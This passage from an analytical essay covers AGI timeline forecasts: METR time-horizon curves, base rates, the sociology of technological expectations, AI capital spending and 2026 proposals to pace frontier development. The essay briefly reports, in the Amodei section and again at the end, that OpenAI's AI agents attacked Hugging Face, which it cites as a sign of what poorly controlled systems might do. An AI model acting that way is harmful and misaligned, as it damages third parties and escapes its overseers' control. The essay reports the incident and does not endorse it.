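Fisher and Severini's thesis fits century-long forecasts well. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had earlier extrapolated from the growth of coal output, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His first readers would not live to see whether he was right, so they could judge him only by their own ideas about history. Kurzweil's readers in 2005 were in much the same position.

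Forecasts about METR's chart can be checked much sooner. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models. The curve matched the horizons much better than METR's exponential did, but they warn that the comparison isn't fair because METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. The logistic curve reached its midpoint on June 6, 2025, eight months before they published.

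A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so this curve had to level off at roughly five hours. The preprint is dated February 9, 2026. Eleven days later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

Ge and colleagues also built a second model, which multiplies a language model's basic ability by its ability to reason and gives each its own S-curve. Its forecast stayed close to METR's until July 2026 and then leveled off. METR's November figures show no sign of that plateau, although they come from a longer set of tasks and so aren't strictly comparable with the older figures.

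Ge and colleagues' second model is still useful for their stated purpose, which was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were rather than to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They prove that several S-curves multiplied together can keep growing quickly until the last one passes its midpoint, after which growth levels off. This is essentially Kurzweil's series of technologies, except that the series ends. They argue that exponential growth lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving, and they leave experts in the field to judge whether another is likely. This dispute about the shape of a curve therefore led back to a question about the technology, the reverse of what Fisher and Severini describe.

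The model that titotal criticized can be checked the same way. Starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025, plain exponential growth gives about three and a half hours in September 2026, and the superexponential curve gives just under six. Ramez Naam's estimate for that month was 26.7 hours. If he is right, both curves were too slow without any allowance for AI speeding up research. But the superexponential curve could still be absurdly high in 2029, so this doesn't vindicate it.

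A forecaster who extends METR's chart by 20 months also has less to prove than Kurzweil. She needs only five or six more doublings, not a law that covers the whole of history, and she could be right even if growth stopped soon afterward.

### Base rates or direct evidence?

For longer forecasts and for trends that nobody fully understands, a forecaster can start from how often similar things have happened before (the base rate). People who study one technology closely may exaggerate how different it is from earlier ones, and base rates help correct for this.

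The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue partly from history in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy gradually, as earlier inventions did. The journalist Derek Thompson lists some of the patterns they point to. New technologies such as railroads have often produced bubbles and monopolies, and the internal combustion engine eliminated some jobs while creating others. These patterns are good evidence about what happens once people have a technology, but they are little help in predicting when AI will reach a given level of ability, unless the definition of AGI includes adoption by employers.

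Base rates can also favor the AGI forecasters. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects cases in which experts wrongly predicted that a trend would soon level off. Energy forecasters kept predicting that solar growth would slow, and the United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would stop falling. Alexander chose these examples to make his point, and Modis's AIDS forecast is a counterexample. A fair count would include every trend that someone expected to flatten, whether or not it did.

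For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, under which the trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted *T* years has a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of lasting at least another *t* years. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so *T* is seven years. The trend then has about an 81% chance of lasting the 20 months needed to reach the year-long project, but only about a 26% chance of lasting another 20 years.

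The result depends on when the trend is taken to have started. METR's time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, and if that faster trend is the relevant one, the chance that it continues for another 20 months falls to about 64%. Forecasters can't tell from history which trend to use, so their view of the past does affect their answer here, though less than it would over 20 years.

Alexander thinks anyone who says the trend will stop soon has to explain why, while Fisher and Severini think the people who expect a transformation have to make the case for it. Lindy's law suggests that Alexander is right for forecasts over the next two years, and Fisher and Severini for forecasts over the next twenty.

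Direct evidence should count for more than base rates when people understand what drives a trend. Epidemiologists can predict the end of an epidemic from how fast it spreads and how many people can still catch it. An engineer could have predicted that the airspeed record would stall at around 3,500 kilometers per hour, the limit of the last engine design anyone funded. AI forecasters know roughly how many data centers companies will build over the next few years but much less about whether researchers will keep finding new methods, so the case for direct evidence is strong for 2027 and weak for 2040.

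Some forecasters expect AI itself to make past rates of progress irrelevant. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic", because it expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it is hard to understand one worldview from inside another. Both groups therefore describe their dispute much as Fisher and Severini would. But self-improvement within ten years is a prediction that can turn out false, and the two groups were able to set out their rival expectations in a joint Asterisk article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

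They may also accept some of the same evidence. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, such as scoring philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended work. If next year's models do well on such tasks, he will have a reason to expect faster change, regardless of his view of the history of railroads.

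## Can belief, money and politics change the date?

AGI forecasts can change when AGI arrives, just as a forecast of an epidemic can change the epidemic because people who hear it may stay at home. An investor who thinks AGI is near may pay for a data center that brings it nearer, while a legislator who thinks so may vote for a law that delays it. Sociologists call a prediction performative when it helps to bring about or prevent what it predicts.

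Most cultural critics treat beliefs about AGI as poor evidence of when it will arrive, but those beliefs can also influence when it arrives. They do this mainly by affecting the supply of money, chips, power and researchers, which the fourth premise of a timeline forecast assumes will keep growing.

### Moore's law

*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) reviewed research on such effects. The central idea is that a promise about a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise easier to keep. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) had already argued that this matters most before a technology reaches the market, when it still needs funding but nobody has shown that it is useful.

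The standard example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. Chipmakers came to plan around the prediction. A company that expected its rivals to double their components in two years had to do the same or lose customers, and from the 1990s the industry published roadmaps listing what each new generation of chips would require and when. Moore's prediction stayed roughly accurate for decades partly because so many people spent money to meet it.

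A shared expectation can attract funding and help people coordinate their work, but the work still has to be physically possible. In the early 2000s Intel also expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz within about a decade, but faster chips ran too hot, and speeds stalled at just under 4 gigahertz.

"AGI by 2028" is also less useful to an engineer than Moore's law was. Someone designing a chip in 1990 knew roughly how many components it needed, but nobody knows how much computing AGI needs. The narrower belief that more computing will produce better models probably works more like Moore's law, because AI companies share it and each is afraid of falling behind.

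### Two essays about the future

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) studies how AI companies promote such expectations. He borrows the term "sociotechnical imaginary" from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who used it for a shared picture of a desirable technological future that institutions promote until people take it for granted. Their examples were national, such as South Korea's plans for nuclear power. Barkett applies the idea to two essays from fall 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*.

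Amodei's essay is about ten times as long as Altman's and far more cautious in tone, but Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

- **Disowning hype.** Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts that AI could double the human lifespan.
- **Making AI look like the next step in history.** Altman places an "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, as if nobody had chosen to build it.
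- **Admitting risks without shrinking the promises.** Altman grants that the story won't be entirely positive, and immediately adds that the upside is tremendous.
- **Making the companies seem indispensable.** Neither man mentions revenue, investors or competitors.

Barkett concludes that the companies' position, and not just their leaders' personalities, pushes them toward this kind of story. The reading is perceptive, but two essays from rival companies in the same few weeks aren't enough to separate the effect of position from imitation or genre conventions. Barkett acknowledges that he has no similar company with a different vision for comparison. His evidence that Amodei presents AGI as inevitable is also thin. The passage he relies on most makes a prediction about politics, not about when AGI will arrive. In it, Amodei says that humanity was already heading toward democracy and the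 rule of law, and that AI could speed this up.

A close reading also can't show that anyone believed the essays, let alone invested because of them. Barkett acknowledges this and says he isn't calling Altman or Amodei wrong. But he argues that such visions crowd out alternatives, including AI development at a different pace. Less than two years later Amodei was asking for a slower pace, so his own vision hadn't stopped him from considering that alternative.

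### How neural networks lost their support

An older case offers better evidence about funding. Researchers and funders abandoned neural networks in the 1960s, two decades before the field revived, and for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) was able to interview the people who had controlled the money.

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify patterns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. The US Office of Naval Research paid for it, and a press release in 1958 helped make it famous. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert thought such projects were wasting money and talent, and set out to show what perceptrons couldn't do. They published the results in 1969 as *Perceptrons*.

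Their mathematics concerned perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable connections. A simple one has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1, and answers "yes" when

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *θ*

The machine can learn any weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and any threshold *θ*. To output "yes" only when exactly one input is on, it must output "no" when both are off, so *θ* can't be negative. It must also output "yes" for each input alone, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must both be larger than *θ*. But then their sum is also larger than *θ*, so the machine wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are on.

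Researchers already knew that a second layer solves this problem, but they lacked a good method for training several layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that adding layers would be "sterile", yet many people took their book as proof that the whole approach was a dead end.

Olazaran argues that the mathematics did not require this conclusion, and that it prevailed because its supporters had more allies. Researchers who programmed computers to manipulate symbols had the support of ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which could spend millions. Most of their opponents had moved to other work. Bernard Widrow's group had turned to signal processing, and a team at SRI moved into robotics after its funding ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt was still working on a perceptron that would see, hear and speak, but he couldn't raise enough money for it and died in 1971.

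The book can't have caused all of this, because much of the decline came before it. Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI research at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt was failing to attract more money well before 1969. Growth in American science funding had slowed from about 1965, and military agencies increasingly wanted practical results. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) argues more broadly that controversy has affected both AI funding and the aims of many research programs.

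The length of the delay is also hard to estimate. The field probably lost at most twenty years, since neural networks were out of favor for roughly that long. Marshall Yovits, who had supported Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought a large machine would have been "pointless" with the hardware of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Perceptron Controversy* similarly argues that early neural-network hardware would have used an unaffordable amount of silicon. But finding a way to train networks with several layers was mostly a mathematical problem, and more people working on it might have solved it sooner. Lost support therefore probably delayed the ideas more than it delayed machines powerful enough to use them.

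### From belief to computing power

Today belief in AGI leads to investment, which pays for chips and electricity. Researchers use these to run experiments and train models, and more capable models strengthen the belief. The sums are far larger than Rosenblatt's. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expected to spend $720–740 billion over the year. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts this at nearly three times the total two years earlier, which is growth of about 70% a year.

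Some of this money doesn't depend on belief in AGI, because these companies also have customers who want chatbots, coding tools and ordinary cloud computing. Nobody has measured how much the companies would spend if everyone decided AGI was decades away. Money also takes time to turn into computing power. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

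The growth of effective compute gives a rough idea of how much computing power has contributed to progress. Scott Alexander reported that it grew 10.7-fold a year. Algorithms supplied a factor of three, so physical computing must have supplied the remaining factor of about 3.6. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, computing accounts for about 54% of the growth and algorithms for 46%. Computing's true share is probably larger, because researchers also need it for the experiments that improve algorithms.

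Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as developers have now. The time it takes is:

years = log(1,000) / log(annual growth factor)

At tenfold growth a year, close to the recent rate, this takes 3 years. At threefold growth it takes about 6.3 years. Growth would be roughly threefold if the physical computing used for training stopped growing while algorithms improved as before. If a shortage of experiments also slowed algorithmic progress, so that effective compute only doubled each year, AGI would take about 10 years.

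The delay also depends on when investment falls. If growth stays at tenfold a year for two more years and then drops to threefold, developers will have covered a factor of 100 before the slowdown. The remaining factor of 10 then takes 2.1 years, making 4.1 in total. If AGI is only a factor of 10 away, threefold growth means waiting about two years instead of one. A fall in investment in 2028 can't affect a forecast of AGI in 2027, but it could move a forecast of 2032 by several years.

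If hype raises billions of dollars for chips, it should make AGI arrive sooner, provided that current methods can reach it at all, which is awkward for critics who call AGI forecasts hype. This is true whether or not the hype is sincere, because the money buys the same chips. Hype could still delay AGI by drawing researchers into a method that can't work, or by causing a crash when the promises fail.

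### What could slow the spending

Investors were already nervous about AI spending in the fall of 2026. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that this worry helped to wipe $1 trillion off the Nasdaq 100, and that the spending could reach $828 billion at five companies that year. Share prices fell, but the four companies in Fitzgerald's count had barely changed their spending plans for the year. The spending was reducing their cash, though, so they would increasingly depend on lenders and shareholders who could lose patience.

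Local opposition to data centers works more slowly. A company refused by one county can still build elsewhere, though finding another site may delay it by months. Opposition would affect AGI dates much more if it spread to most places with enough electricity, or if it led to national rules. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that House Republican leaders scheduled a vote in September on who should pay for data centers' power connections. Making the companies pay would raise the price of computing without limiting how much a rich company could buy.

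Laws could affect the date more directly. Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, that many members of the Congress elected in November want strict regulation of AI. The president, whose administration prefers light regulation, could veto it.

### Proposals to pace development

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but it didn't commit anyone to slowing down. Fortune (2026) reports that the signers, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted these tools in case slowing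 down ever became necessary.

Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also wrote that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had shown what poorly controlled systems might do. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

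In November, Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit independent evaluators. The government could block dangerous training or releases, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. Amodei still rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

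In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates how much these measures would change the dates. A 60- to 90-day wait that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

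The delays are short because research continues with the older models during the wait. They also suggest that the waiting period alone would not add the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He assumes, optimistically, that there are six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would then delay that level by only 84 days, even if all other research stopped during each wait.

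David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected from the other side, calling Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules to its own advantage (AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026)). In October he had complained more specifically that a draft bill written by Anthropic, which applied to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). That is a reasonable objection to a fixed threshold, because computing gets cheaper and more companies cross the line each year, but Congress could raise the threshold.

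Some evidence fits Sacks's suspicion. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its 14-day wait, so investors evidently didn't expect the plan to hurt the company much. But one morning's share price can have many causes, and the heads of several rival companies made similar requests. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Even a law that favored Anthropic could delay AGI, so Sacks's objection affects the date mainly by making such a law less likely to pass.

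### Which forecasts allow for this?

Forecasters treat these influences very differently:

| Forecast | What it assumes about money, chips and policy |
|---|---|
| Extending METR's chart | Whatever drove past growth continues |
| Cotra's 2020 report | Spending and the price of computing follow explicit projections |
| Davidson's research loop | Asks whether progress could accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips |
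| Christiano's one-in-three chance | Nobody slows development down |
| AI Futures Project, since August 2026 | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
| Grace and colleagues, every task | Science continues without major disruption |

A fall in investment would most weaken forecasts that depend on ever more chips. It would matter less for a forecast based on a research loop that can run on existing chips, though nobody has shown that such a loop would keep going.

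A forecast of when AGI will actually arrive has to account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by the end of 2028 if nothing slows development and a 20% chance if something does, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%. If her forecast then frightens legislators enough to make a slowdown 60% likely, the chance falls to 36%. Her forecast would have become less likely to come true because she made it, even if she made no technical mistake.

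### When AI can do something and when it matters

AI may also gain an ability long before that ability changes most people's lives. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from the making of useful products, and both from adoption, which requires people and organizations to change how they work. Each stage has its own obstacles, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades.

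One of their examples is the electrification of factories. Owners who just replaced a steam engine with a big electric motor gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once builders had redesigned factories so that each machine had its own small motor and could stand wherever the work required. A hospital that buys an AI system may likewise have to change its records, its training and its rules about who is responsible for mistakes.

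They expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate when its maker tested it. But it relied partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, and by then the doctor already suspected an infection. When independent researchers tested it in a hospital, it missed about two-thirds of cases. Experiences like this give hospitals good reason to test new systems slowly, however well those systems score on benchmarks.

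Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can be important. In a later guide to the essay, they stressed that it can also be unpredictable. Their argument is compatible with an early date for AGI if AGI is defined by what a system can do. Someone could expect a system to meet Shane Legg's definition of Minimal AGI by 2028 and still expect most hospitals to look familiar in 2035.

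The AI Futures Project replied that people are adopting language models faster than the essay suggests, including in work where mistakes matter. That seems right for tools that need only a browser, though asking a chatbot a question is a much smaller change than reorganizing a hospital around one. The project's more important objection is that AI can speed up AI research before the rest of the economy has adopted it. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports this, since a single company produced the acceleration METR measured.

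In a joint Asterisk article, the two groups later agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that a strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be normal. They therefore disagreed mainly about whether such a system was coming soon.

Slow adoption can also delay AGI itself. If hospitals, banks and factories take twenty years to find good uses for AI, they may not pay enough in the meantime to justify spending $720 billion a year on it, and investors may stop funding it before AGI arrives. Some harms don't depend on wide adoption. AI agents attacked Hugging Face without it, so the first serious damage from a new ability could come years before most of its benefits.
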